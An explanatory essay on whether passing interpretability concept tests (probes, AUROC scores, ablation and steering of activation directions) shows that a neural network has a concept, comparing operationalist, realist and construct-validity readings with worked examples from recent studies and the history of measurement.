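# Does Passing Concept Tests Show That a Model Has the Concept? Operationalist and Realist Readings

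## What a concept test checks and what it declares in advance

In a concept test, researchers pick a concept that people already have a word for, such as negative sentiment or being tested, and check whether something in a neural network's internal computation corresponds to it. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two approaches to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In reverse engineering, researchers take a network apart and then work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, they start from a human concept and look for parts of the network that correspond to it. Concept tests are the main tool of this second approach, and when a network passes them, researchers often say it "has" or "represents" the concept.

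### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) worked with two small Qwen models whose activations have 896 and 2,048 numbers. Training produced these numbers, and nobody assigned a meaning to any of them.

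An activation with 896 entries is a point in a space of 896 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. Projecting an activation onto a direction gives one number, the score. In two dimensions, for example, take the direction v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. A film review with the activation (3, 1) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and a review with the activation (−1, 2) scores 1.0. If v is a candidate for negative sentiment, the first review is more negative by this measure.

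The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract averages. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for the concept of being tested. They reused 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. One prompt in each pair tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference between the two activations across the pairs and scaled the result to length 1. With their choice of sign, a low score means a prompt looks like a test.

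The other common way is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from the model's activations. To train a probe for negative sentiment, researchers might take the activations from 1,000 labeled reviews and adjust one weight per entry in the activation vector until the weighted sum is high for negative reviews and low for the rest. The weights of a linear probe form a vector, so they also give a direction. Both methods need labels, and as Sharkey and colleagues point out, researchers can only probe for concepts they have already defined precisely enough to label.

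### The encoding test

An encoding test checks whether the target concept can be read from a model's activations. The researcher uses one set of labelled inputs to find a direction in the activations, then runs the model on held-out inputs. Projecting each held-out input's activation at a chosen layer and token onto that direction gives a score. The researcher then measures how well the scores separate inputs with the concept from inputs without it.

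The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random example of the concept scores above a random non-example. Suppose three negative reviews score 5, 3 and 2 on a direction for negative sentiment, and two positive reviews score 4 and 1. The negative review scores higher in four of the six possible negative-positive pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and needs no cut-off, so an AUROC of 0.93 does not mean 93% accuracy.

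Researchers can make a test stricter by narrowing the comparison. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of whether activations carry a signal of correctness, compares a passing attempt only with failing attempts at the same problem, so that easy problems cannot inflate the result. But it reports the AUROC of the best layer, and it picks that layer using the same scores it reports. The reported AUROC will tend to be higher than that layer would score on new data.

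Heidari and colleagues tested their direction on 100 real user conversations and 100 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, resampled ten times. This material was quite unlike the 16 pairs. In all six models the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer, and a control with random probes indicated that the separation was not a generic property of the activations. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the same procedure gave values below chance. The claim that "the model encodes being tested" therefore summarizes a result at a particular layer, on particular prompts.

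Even a perfect AUROC would not show that the model uses the information. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and recommend using successful probes only to generate hypotheses.

### The use test

A use test changes the model's activations along the direction and checks whether its behaviour changes in the way expected for that concept. Two interventions are standard.

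Ablation removes the component of the activation along the direction. For a direction v of length 1 and an activation h, the new activation is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v .$$

In the small example, h = (3, 1) has a score of 2.6 on v. Subtracting 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from h leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a score of zero on v. The part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

Steering adds to the component instead: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the activation becomes (4.2, 2.6) and the score rises from 2.6 to 4.6. Khan and colleagues set α to 1%, 2.5% or 5% of the activation's length, so the push is proportionate for every token.

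The researcher chooses a task in which the concept ought to matter, records the model's performance, then intervenes and measures again. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used film-review phrases that the model Pythia-2.8b had already classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. Ablating the sentiment direction at every token and every layer reduced accuracy to 62%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels.

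On its own, such a drop could mean that any tampering damages the model, so the researcher repeats the intervention along random directions as a control. Tigges and colleagues found that random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), steering a model from English towards Chinese produced output that was 99.4% Chinese, against 2.7% with random directions of equal length. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) reports ablation and steering effects for moral concepts but no random-direction control, so it describes the effects as consistent with use and not as proof of it.

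Removing a random direction is a weak control, though. In a space of d dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/d of an activation's squared length, so removing it barely changes the activation. Khan and colleagues removed a seven-dimensional space of emotion directions from the smaller Qwen model, and its accuracy in classifying the sentiment of tweets fell by 9.33 percentage points. Removing a random seven-dimensional space lowered it by 0.78 points. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations about six times as much, measured by squared length. When the researchers scaled that change down to match the random one, keeping the model, tweets and emotion space the same, the accuracy loss in excess of the random control fell from 8.55 points to 2.39.

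Other controls rule out other explanations. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, looked for directions that correspond to 17 broad categories of disease and used four:

- They shuffled the disease labels and ran the whole search again, in case the search procedure returns helpful directions even where no concept lies behind the labels.
- They steered with the direction for the wrong disease category, in case any push towards medical content helps.
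- They steered with random directions of the same size.
- They steered with the vector that most directly raises the probability of the correct answer letter, in case the supposed concept was only a shortcut to the output.

### The verdict as a formula

Put together, the two tests give a rule. A direction v passes for a concept C if

$$E(v, C, D) \ge \tau_E \quad \text{and} \quad U(v, C, D') \ge \tau_U .$$

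E is the result of the encoding test on the inputs D, U is the result of the use test on the inputs D′, and the two τ are thresholds. The declared criteria are the inputs, measures, controls and thresholds, fixed and stated before anyone knows the result. A direction that meets these criteria is called a validated direction, whatever the reason it passed.

The short formula involves many choices. For example, a team might want to know whether a model has the concept of negative sentiment.

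| Choice | Place in the formula | What the team declares |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | C | Two annotators mark each review as negative or not |
| Inputs for the encoding test | D | 1,000 held-out film reviews, half of them negative |
| Measure of encoding | E | AUROC |
| Threshold for encoding | τ_E | 0.90 |
| Inputs for the use test | D′ | 500 further film reviews for the model to classify |
| Measure of use | U | Points of accuracy lost when the team ablates v |
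| Threshold for use | τ_U | 10 points |
| Control | Part of U | A random direction, ablated in the same way |

The AUROC is 0.93, meaning v correctly ranks 232,500 of the 250,000 possible pairs of a negative and a non-negative review. Ablating v lowers accuracy by 12 points, from 91% to 79%, while ablating the random direction lowers it by 1 point. Both results meet their thresholds, so v passes. It would also pass if the team counted only the 11-point loss beyond the control.

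The team could have chosen differently in every row of the table. For instance, it draws the inputs from a population of cases called the test distribution. Wilam (2026) argues in *Calibrated concept profiles* that researchers should declare this population because any reading of a model's neurons is relative to it. Other choices, such as the layer and strength of the intervention, do not appear in the formula at all. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) declared a demanding rule for steering. The direction for a target such as Paris had to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about a control such as Tokyo, the Tokyo direction had to reverse the effect, and random directions had to fail to produce it. When they picked the layer and strength by hand, 25% to 88% of concepts passed, depending on which of five Qwen models they tested.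 When they chose the layer and strength on separate concepts and enlarged the set to 24 concepts, 71% to 100% passed.

Fixing the criteria beforehand stops researchers from adjusting them to fit the result. Tigges and colleagues say of their own work that small datasets combined with many settings and metrics carry a constant risk of gaming the measures. Declaring criteria in advance does not protect against a poor choice of labels or inputs, so a team acting in good faith can still declare and pass the wrong test.

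### A real protocol: the neutrino model

*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) has the clearest numerical protocol of this kind. It examines PolarBERT, a network that takes in pulses of light recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. PolarBERT condenses each event into a summary of 256 numbers, and a small final network, the direction head, uses that summary to compute where the neutrino came from. The data were simulated, so the researchers knew the true direction for every event.

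They began by training a sparse autoencoder rather than a probe. This second network rewrites the 256 numbers as 1,024 others, called latents, of which about 16 are active for an average event. Each latent has its own direction in the activation space. They gave the autoencoder no concept labels, so they still had to test whether any latent matched a physical concept.

One target concept was a clean event, in which pulses flagged as more prone to noise make up less than 5% of all pulses and less than 5% of the measured light. Its opposite was an event dominated by flagged pulses. The researchers used separate groups of events to propose candidates, confirm them and intervene, and they fixed each rule before the evaluation it applied to.

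| Stage | Fixed criterion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | High rank by association with the concept | 13 listed, out of 1,024 latents |
| Validated read-out | AUROC of at least 0.75 and survival of every matched control that could be computed, then a re-test on separate events | 2 primary, plus 1 secondary that survived the controls but missed the AUROC bar |
| Causal feature for the direction head | Removal adds at least 0.05° of error, at least 2 standard deviations above the matched controls, and does so selectively for the concept | None |
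| Causal feature for the uncertainty head | Removal shifts the predicted log error by at least 0.02, at least 2 standard deviations from the matched controls | Both primary read-outs, one of them only in the main autoencoder |

The matched controls at the read-out stage account for nuisance attributes, which are properties distinct from the target concept that may occur with it in the data. Clean events also tend to be bright, so a latent that responds to brightness would look like a latent for cleanliness. The researchers therefore compared clean and noisy events with similar pulse counts, total charge and direction of arrival. The best latent, number 640, reached an AUROC of 0.911 on the confirmation events and 0.787 under the strictest matching. It passed, but the researchers named it a "bright-clean" read-out because part of its separation evidently came from attributes that accompany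 cleanliness. For latent 195, which responds to noisy events, one kind of matching was impossible because the two classes hardly overlapped. The rule is therefore worded to cover only controls that can be computed.

The researchers rejected nine of the other ten candidates and kept one, number 973, as a "support" latent that did not count as a read-out. Some of the rejected latents would have looked convincing in a selection of examples. Among the 1% of events that activated latent 946 most strongly, clean events were 15 times as common as in the data overall. But its AUROC was 0.601, and it fell to 0.510, practically chance, under matching.

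For the use test, the researchers set a latent to zero and compared the effect with the effects of 20 removals of other latents that were active about equally often. Removing latent 640 raised the direction head's error by 0.034°, against 0.024° for unrelated latents. By comparison, replacing the entire summary with an average one shifted the predicted direction by 56.4°. The direction head therefore makes almost no use of a concept that easily passes the encoding test.

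The researchers then trained a new head on the same frozen summary to predict the size of the direction error. Removing latent 640 shifted this uncertainty head's predicted log error by 0.31, more than fifteen times the threshold, and the effect recurred in all four independently trained autoencoders. Latent 195 also passed, with a shift of 0.059, but its counterparts in two other autoencoders produced shifts of only 0.011 and 0.015, and the fourth autoencoder had no counterpart.

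So the same direction, with the same encoding result, fails the use test for one head and passes it for another. The verdict is therefore incomplete unless U in the formula specifies which behaviour it measures. A latent can also fail the encoding test and pass the use test. Latent 973 had failed as a read-out, but removing it raised the direction error by more than 13°. The direction head depends heavily on that latent, and nobody can say what concept it stands for.

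### From "v passed" to "the model has C"

Researchers describe results like these in quite different terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues require that a concept be readable from the activations and that it shape the output, and they conclude that clinical concept centres exist in all eleven models they tested. In two of the eleven, however, no average steering effect remained after they subtracted the effect of random directions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), on whether models encode the direction of cause and effect, is more cautious. It states its conditions for using the word "encode" (a correct linear readout, a reversed readout when the case is reversed, and controls at chance) and describes the claim as deliberately narrow, with no implication of human-style understanding. Philosophers have also proposed conditions, including Jacqueline Harding's criteria for representation.

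In the invented case, everyone can agree that v reached 0.93 and 12 points, above the thresholds of 0.90 and 10 points. What does saying "the model has the concept of negative sentiment" add?

On the operationalist reading, saying that a model has the concept adds nothing that a report should claim beyond the pass itself. In strict operationalism, this is because having the concept just means passing the declared tests. In modest operationalism, it is because the report should state the pass and leave open whether the model has the concept in any further sense. On the realist reading, saying that the model has the concept adds a claim of fact, since a model has or lacks the concept independently of any test, and the tests are fallible evidence of whether it does. On the construct-validity reading, which comes from the theory of psychological testing, it adds an interpretation of the score,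 and the pass supports that interpretation to the degree that a wider body of evidence and theory does.

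## The operationalist reading: the claim goes no further than the declared tests

Operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for applying it, comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who studied matter under extreme pressure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he reached pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge broke down on the way. He had to devise new ones, which gave him a practical reason to ask what "pressure" meant beyond the range of the old gauges.

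### One word for several lengths

Bridgman (1927) wrote in *The Logic of Modern Physics* that we mean by any concept "nothing more than a set of operations". His main example is length. We measure a house lot by laying a rod along it end to end and counting. We survey a large tract of land by measuring one base line with a tape and calculating the rest from the angles between beams of light, assuming that light travels in straight lines and obeys Euclid's geometry. For remote stars, astronomers use rougher inferences, such as a link between a star's brightness and its spectrum. Physicists calculate the distance between two planes of atoms in a crystal, about 3 × 10⁻⁸ cm, by putting X-ray measurements into an equation from the wave theory of light.

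Bridgman concluded that these are several concepts under one name, and that strictly each should have its own. Physicists keep the single word because measurements by rod and by light beam agree, within experimental error, wherever anyone has compared them. Bridgman regarded the shared word as a convenience, and warned that finer experiments might one day show that the two measurements differ.

Bridgman also concluded that talk of Newton's absolute time is meaningless, not merely false, because no operation measures it. He held that a concept has no meaning in regions that experiment has not reached, so any statement about those regions is an extrapolation that later experiments will have to justify. He had special relativity in mind. Physicists had called distant events "simultaneous" without asking what procedure would show whether they were, and he thought that asking would have prepared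 them for Einstein.

### Intelligence as what the tests test

Four years before Bridgman's book, the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test." He meant this as a narrow starting definition, which psychologists could widen as they learned more. He thought it was supported by the facts that people's scores barely change when they repeat a test and that the differences between people stay roughly the same on another test.

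He began widening it at once. Separate tests within a battery correlated less with one another than whole batteries did, and the usual explanation was that each test measured a special ability plus a factor common to all of them. By the end of the article he was comparing intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, which already goes beyond a test score.

Boring's student S. S. Stevens became the most aggressive promoter of what psychologists called operationism. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, defined hunger for his experiments as the time since the last feeding, without denying that hunger is also a feeling. Bridgman was unhappy with much of this. In 1938 he conceded that his remark about synonymy went too far when taken out of context, and in 1953 he complained that he had created a Frankenstein. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who had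 a long dispute with Bridgman, wrote in *Cumulative Record* that nobody could take the synonymy literally, but that nobody had found an equally explicit replacement. By 1955, when Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl rejected strict operationism for psychological tests, few philosophers still defended it.

### What the strict and the modest versions say about a direction

In the invented film-review case, the direction v passed with an AUROC of 0.93. On the strict operationalist view, having the concept is the same thing as passing the test. So if the team had declared a threshold of 0.95, the model would have lacked the concept, although nothing inside it would have been different. The strict operationalist can accept this, because a test with a different threshold defines a different concept.

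Modest operationalism only limits what a report may claim, so even a realist can follow it out of caution. For example, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) takes the realist line that a test is valid only if the attribute it measures exists and causes the scores. Since nobody can assume that such attributes exist in a language model, it recommends a label tied to the measured behaviour, such as "response-organization tendency" instead of "conscientiousness". A researcher may speak of "conscientiousness-analogous" responses after arguing for some continuity with the human trait, and of conscientiousness itself only after showing that the measurements are equivalent. Under that rule, v would at first be called a "film-review negativity score".

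### The case for stopping at the pass

If researchers claim only that a model passed the declared tests, other people can check the claim. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026), for example, studies long calculations in which language models write a minus where a plus belongs but carry out every later step correctly. The researchers searched five models for the layers that write the sign and for a direction that separates minus from plus. Before scoring any held-out case for a model, they committed a plan to git, a version-control system that keeps a dated record of changes. Each plan fixed the data, the layers, the method for finding the direction and six predictions, nearly all with a numerical threshold. Of the 30 combinations of model and prediction, 29 had a threshold when tested. Of these, 23 passed, and the researchers reported the six misses.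 In Gemma, the held-out data showed that they had registered the wrong pair of layers, but they still scored the registered pair.

Someone who is sure that these models grasp what a minus sign means and someone who thinks the idea absurd can agree on all 29 verdicts. Bridgman himself would not have stressed this advantage, since he held that operations were private to the person performing them. The psychologists and the logical positivists valued operations for being public. They have the stronger case when models are open and the code is released, because anyone can repeat every step.

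Operational definitions also help people find out what they disagree about. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, recall heated conversations about whether networks have a "world model" in which it was unclear what the two sides were disputing. They propose a definition that experiments can test. Let W be the world, α the process that turns it into the network's input, and f₁ the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

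$$\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha .$$

For sentiment, φ is a human labeller's judgement of how the writer feels, and g could be the projection onto one direction. The equation then requires the projection to agree with the labeller, at least approximately.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. If an equally simple function of the raw input can recover the model M, the network did not learn M. If a simple function of the output can recover it, the network had to contain that information to perform the task. They also ask whether M governs some aspect of the output.

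The direction v would probably fail the condition on outputs, because the task in the invented case is to classify reviews as negative, and the answer already reveals the sentiment. So v passes one reasonable set of criteria and fails another. Declaring the criteria lets two teams identify the condition on which they differ, which they could miss if they asked only whether the model "understands" sentiment.

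The last advantage is that an operationalist has little to retract. If v later performs badly on a new kind of text, the claim about film reviews is still true.

### Four objections from psychology

The philosopher of science Elina Vessonen defends "local operationalism", the view that scientists can, and sometimes should, define a concept by a test, for instance depression by a score on a rating scale. She borrows from Rudolf Carnap the idea that scientists engineer their concepts and revise them as evidence comes in. On this view, a good concept is exact, simple, close to existing usage and, above all, fruitful for making generalizations. She uses these ideas to answer four standard objections to operationalism. Her examples come from psychology, and some of her answers carry over from questionnaires to directions better than others.

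The first objection is that operationalism multiplies concepts. If every test defines its own concept, there are as many concepts as tests, and the philosopher Carl Hempel thought this would make science unmanageable. This has already happened to some extent in interpretability, where *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that researchers mean by the word "feature", including individual neurons and directions. A strict operationalist would also have to count sentiment tested on film reviews (Tigges and colleagues) and sentiment tested on tweets (Khan and colleagues) as two concepts, so neither result could confirm the other. Even one direction can yield two concepts, since it may pass the encoding test and fail the use test. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), removing a direction that had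 just cleared the 0.70 bar for probe quality changed nothing.

Vessonen replies that scientists keep the useful concepts and drop the rest, and that they can link the ones they keep. Psychiatric researchers, for example, compared patients' scores on two depression scales and used regression to find which score on one corresponds to remission on the other. This works for two directions in the same model, because a researcher can score the same reviews with both and compare the results. It works less well between models. Anyone can fill in a questionnaire, but a direction of 896 numbers can't be applied to a model whose activations have 2,048, even though the new model can be given the same test.

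Agreement between two sets of numbers doesn't show that they measure the same thing. *Operationism again* points out that a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly might both read 37. Weeding out poor concepts is also slow. A century after Boring, *We urgently need a culture of multi-operationalization in psychological research* (2024) warns that many scientific results may be artefacts of how researchers chose to operationalize their concepts.

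The second charge is that operationalists are antirealists, who deny that anything exists behind the test or that anyone could know about it. Vessonen describes an early intelligence researcher who has put together a set of puzzles but doesn't know what makes some people better at them. The researcher defines intelligence by the test "for now", out of caution and not because she thinks there is nothing else to find. This reply applies almost unchanged to concept tests for models, and interpretability researchers have an advantage over the psychologist because they can record and alter every activation. But the reply depends on the words "for now", because if nobody intends to investigate further, the cautious definition and the antirealist one are the same in practice.

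Critics also fear that if a test defines well-being, a researcher who dislikes a result can keep redefining well-being until a better one appears. Vessonen answers that a concept has to stay close to ordinary usage and support generalizations, and that whether it supports them depends on the facts. For directions, declaring the criteria in advance prevents the crudest abuse, but researchers still choose what counts as a pass. One of Agarwal and colleagues' six predictions was that removing the sign direction would shift the models' errors, except in Phi-4, where they predicted no effect or a backfire. The exception was a sensible forecast, but it meant that the same line of the scorecard could pass in one model because the direction worked and in another because it did not. The total of 23 passes does not separate the two cases, so readers need to know what each test required before they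 can conclude anything about a concept from a pass.

The remaining objection concerns measurement. We normally say that one thermometer is more accurate than another, and a strict operationalist cannot, because each thermometer defines its own temperature. Jané (2024), in *Respectful Operationalism, Realism, and Models of Measurement Error in Psychometrics*, sets out the difference in equations that apply to concept tests too. Let X be the AUROC of v on one draw of 1,000 reviews and T its true value. Then

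$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{strict:}\quad & X = T \\
\text{looser:}\quad & X = T + e, \quad T = \mathbb{E}[X] \\
\text{realist:}\quad & X = T + b + e .
\end{aligned}
$$

In the strict version of operationalism, there is no error. In the looser version, T is the average score over many draws, so the errors e average to zero by definition. A realist defines T independently of the test and therefore has to allow for a bias b, which repeating the test will not reveal. Suppose v averages 0.93 over many draws, but only 0.80 when negative and positive reviews are of equal length. A realist might say that length inflated the first figure by 0.13, whereas an operationalist would treat the two figures as results of different tests.

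Vessonen concedes the point about accuracy but keeps precision, meaning how closely results agree when researchers repeat the measurement. Precision is hard to achieve with people because they learn, tire and get bored. A network with fixed weights gives the same activations for the same review every time, apart from rounding, so researchers learn nothing by repeating an identical test. The variation that matters comes from changing the inputs, and strict operationalism is least useful for dealing with that variation.

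### Vessonen's respectful operationalism

Vessonen has also proposed what she calls respectful operationalism. In the definition that Jané quotes, a test may define a concept if researchers have validated that the test incorporates the concept's common connotations and that the measure is usable. Jané's example of a test that fails the first condition is a "depression" test that asks only for the respondent's age. The second condition rules out definitions too narrow to use. For example, if a person's true score were whatever they scored on one occasion with one rater, every occasion and every rater would need its own true score.

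Li and colleagues take a similar approach, although they do not use the term. They want their definition to fit the way people already talk about world models, so they do not attribute one to a program that predicts noughts-and-crosses boards perfectly from a lookup table.

A panel of judges would probably say that the test of v covers only part of the concept, because people call complaints, refusals and bad news negative, as well as film reviews. The team could add other kinds of text or choose a narrower name. The panel might also want a different use test, since negative feeling usually shows in what people write as well as in how they classify other people's writing. An earlier study that Li and colleagues discuss came closer to this. Its researchers fixed a single "sentiment neuron" at zero while a network was generating reviews, and the text came out negative. To count as usable, v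 would need to give similar results on new samples of reviews, at a layer the team had picked by a stated rule.

The first condition is a weaker safeguard here than in psychology. Judges can tell from a questionnaire item what respondents are being asked, but they can't tell from a film review which of its properties moves the score on v. Every judge might approve a set of reviews even if the direction responded mostly to length.

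### A test that cannot be wrong

Donald Gillies, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, saw that strict operationalism makes every test automatically valid. If the test defines the concept, it makes no sense to ask whether the test measures the concept correctly. Suppose a company takes v, validated on film reviews, and uses it to flag angry emails from customers, where its AUROC is 0.61. A strict operationalist can't draw the natural conclusion that v was never quite a direction for negative sentiment. They have to say that the concept applied to film reviews and had no meaning for emails until somebody tested them. On this view, the film-review test was not wrong, but it gave no reason to expect v to succeed or fail on emails, which is awkward for anyone who wants to use a direction.

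Results do shift in this way, even between settings more alike than reviews and emails. Agarwal and colleagues removed the sign direction from Gemma while it was replaying correct solutions to determinant problems. The edit spoiled 4 of 33 correct minus signs in the cases they had used to find the layers, but 70 of 93 in held-out cases at the same strength. The first group was selected rather than drawn at random, which probably explains part of the difference. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, reports that even the wording of the prompt affects the direction that a probe finds.

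The history of thermometers shows where the strict view goes wrong. In the 18th century the potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted to measure the heat of kilns so hot that a thermometer's mercury would boil away and its glass would melt. He based a scale on how much clay shrinks at high temperatures, with zero at red heat. As long as he used his own degrees, nobody could fault them, because nothing else defined them. But people wanted to know what the degrees meant in familiar terms, so he converted them to Fahrenheit and got 21,877°F for his air furnace. The converted figures could be challenged. The chemist John Daniell pointed out that silver melts soon after it glows bright red, yet by Wedgwood's figures its melting point was four and a half times red heat.

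Calling v a direction for "negative sentiment" is a conversion of the same kind. Reporting a "score on v" makes no claim about emails, but using the familiar phrase does, because people can already recognize negative emails and can say when v gets them wrong. A strict operationalist wants to use the familiar phrase but cannot do so without being open to that correction.

Modest operationalism avoids part of this problem. It does not define the concept by the test, so it allows that the test might not measure the concept correctly. Its own claim can also be false, for example if some held-out reviews were in the training set. It can also make predictions within the test distribution. If the team drew its 1,000 reviews at random from a large collection, it can expect another 1,000 from the same collection to give an AUROC near 0.93 on statistical grounds alone, without taking a view on whether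 the model has the concept.

Outside the test distribution, a modest operationalist can only test again or make no claim. Where two procedures meet, Bridgman advised finding a range in which both apply and checking that they agree. A team could follow this advice by running v on reviews sent by email, then on complaints, then on ordinary correspondence, widening the claim after each success. Li and colleagues allow for claims of limited range with the term "local world model", meaning a model that holds only for some states of the world. They suspect that researchers will find nothing more general in general-purpose systems.

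The drawback is that the claim does not cover the cases people most want to know about. A company that buys an email monitor will use it on emails nobody has written yet, and v's past passes do not show which of those it will misclassify. The careful wording is also hard to preserve when people outside the laboratory discuss a result. Boring regretted that psychologists had not picked a more technical word than "intelligence". Test scores stopped rising at about fourteen on average, psychologists called the scores "mental age", and the public concluded that America was a nation of fourteen-year-olds.

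Modest operationalism also gives no guidance on what to test next. To choose their matched controls, the neutrino researchers needed an idea of what else a latent might be tracking, such as brightness. A modest operationalist may use such an idea to plan experiments but must leave it out of the claim.

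## The realist reading: the tests are evidence of something that exists apart from them

A realist thinks the model in the invented film-review case could lack the concept of negative sentiment even if the direction v met every declared criterion. The clearest form of this view comes from psychology, where *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid if the attribute it measures exists and variation in that attribute causes variation in the scores. For example, an intelligence test is valid if people really differ in intelligence and those differences help to produce their scores.

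### Validity as a causal claim

The word "causes" matters here because many psychologists have treated validity as a kind of correlation. Borsboom (2003), in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, argues that this leads to absurd results. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning are correlated, since both depend on the strength of the discharge and its distance. A sound meter would predict the brightness very well, but it doesn't measure brightness, because brightness has no effect on the sound. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but nobody thinks bathroom scales measure height. Correlations also depend on the sample. If a set of rods are all the same length, tape measure readings can't correlate with length, even though the tape still measures it.

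AUROC has the same weakness, since it measures only how well the scores track the labels. The direction v could reach 0.93 because negative sentiment moves the activations, or because negative reviews tend to be long and length moves them. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute affects the scores. For v, that would mean tracing how a word like "dreadful" changes the activations from layer to layer.

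On this account, a test is either valid or not as a matter of fact, and validation means finding out which. Researchers can still be more or less confident that a test is valid. Suppose the team thinks v is equally likely to be a sentiment direction or a length direction. If a sentiment direction would pass the declared tests nine times in ten and a length direction six times in ten, a pass raises the probability of sentiment from 50% to 60%. If the team matches the reviews for length, so that a length direction would pass only one time in ten, a pass raises it to 90%.

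The definition is lenient. Borsboom says that bias and unreliability don't directly affect validity, because they concern how well a test measures an attribute, while validity concerns only whether the test measures it at all. So if sentiment and length both change the score, v is still a valid measure of sentiment, though a contaminated one. In a neural network, the score along most directions probably changes a little with most properties of the input, so far too many directions would count as valid measures.

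Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden warn in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that when a test compares people, an attribute may explain the differences between them without playing the same causal role inside any one person. An AUROC likewise compares different reviews. Interpretability researchers can go further than most psychologists because they can change "dreadful" to "wonderful" in a single review and see what happens to its score.

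### The text's sentiment and the model's reading of it

Anyone who applies this definition to a probe has to decide whether the attribute is a property of the text (the review is negative) or a state of the model (the model represents the review as negative). The two differ whenever the model gets a review wrong. For example, both annotators mark a sarcastic review that calls a film "a triumph, if you need the sleep" as negative, but v gives it a low score. v has failed to measure the review's sentiment, but it may have measured the model's state correctly, because the model may have represented the sarcasm as praise.

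Which of the definition's two conditions is harder to meet depends on the case. Some reviews are clearly negative, so for the text's sentiment the open question is whether it causes the score. For the model's state, causation is almost guaranteed because the score is a sum computed from the activations, but it is unclear whether the model has any state that deserves the description "represents the review as negative".

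The encoding test compares v with the annotators' labels, so it evaluates v as a measure of the text. In the invented case, the model classified 91% of reviews correctly. A direction that reproduced its verdicts exactly, scoring 1 for every review the model classified as negative and 0 for the rest, would have an AUROC of 0.91 if errors were equally common in both classes and ties counted as half. A direction with an AUROC of 1.0 would score higher but disagree with the model's verdict on 9% of reviews. It would show that the activations contain the right answer and that the model sometimes fails to use it.

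### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, uses notation that separates the text from the model. A system S performs a task D, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. Harding splits the system at some layer into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into the output S(s). The activations for all the inputs in D make up h(D). For a property Z, such as sentiment, p_Z(s) is the true distribution over labels for the input s. The downstream part's interpretation of h(s) may differ from p_Z(s).

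She suggests that h(D) represents Z if three criteria hold:

- **Information:** h(D) carries information about Z.
- **Use:** S uses that information to perform D.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for h(s) to misrepresent Z for some input s.

To make the information criterion testable, Harding starts from mutual information,

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If half of the reviews are negative, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation, so a probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits guarantees at least 0.6 bits of information. In practice, then, researchers meet the criterion by finding a probe g_Z that succeeds on held-out inputs. That is an encoding test.

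For the use criterion she defines an *ablate* intervention, a function a that changes the activation so that

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{for } Z:\quad & H\big(g_Z(a(h(s)))\big) > H\big(g_Z(h(s))\big) \\
\text{for every other property } Y:\quad & D_{KL}\big(g_Y(h(s)) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h(s)))\big) \approx 0 .
\end{aligned}
$$

In words, probes for Z become less certain, and probes for everything else predict about the same as before (D_KL measures how far one distribution is from another). This must hold for every successful probe that plausibly reads the activation the way the downstream part does. The system uses the information if the intervention makes its output worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If a researcher ablates the information about singular and plural, both probabilities should move towards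 50%. If the model switches to "was" instead, the researcher has probably disturbed something else.

The ordinary use test is a rough version of this. Suppose the model in the small two-dimensional example also encodes length, along the direction (1, 0). Ablating v then removes the sentiment score but also lowers the length score from 3 to 1.44, so either change could explain a drop in accuracy. Comparing v with random directions doesn't show which change is responsible. Harding's condition on other properties would, but researchers can check it only for the properties they think of.

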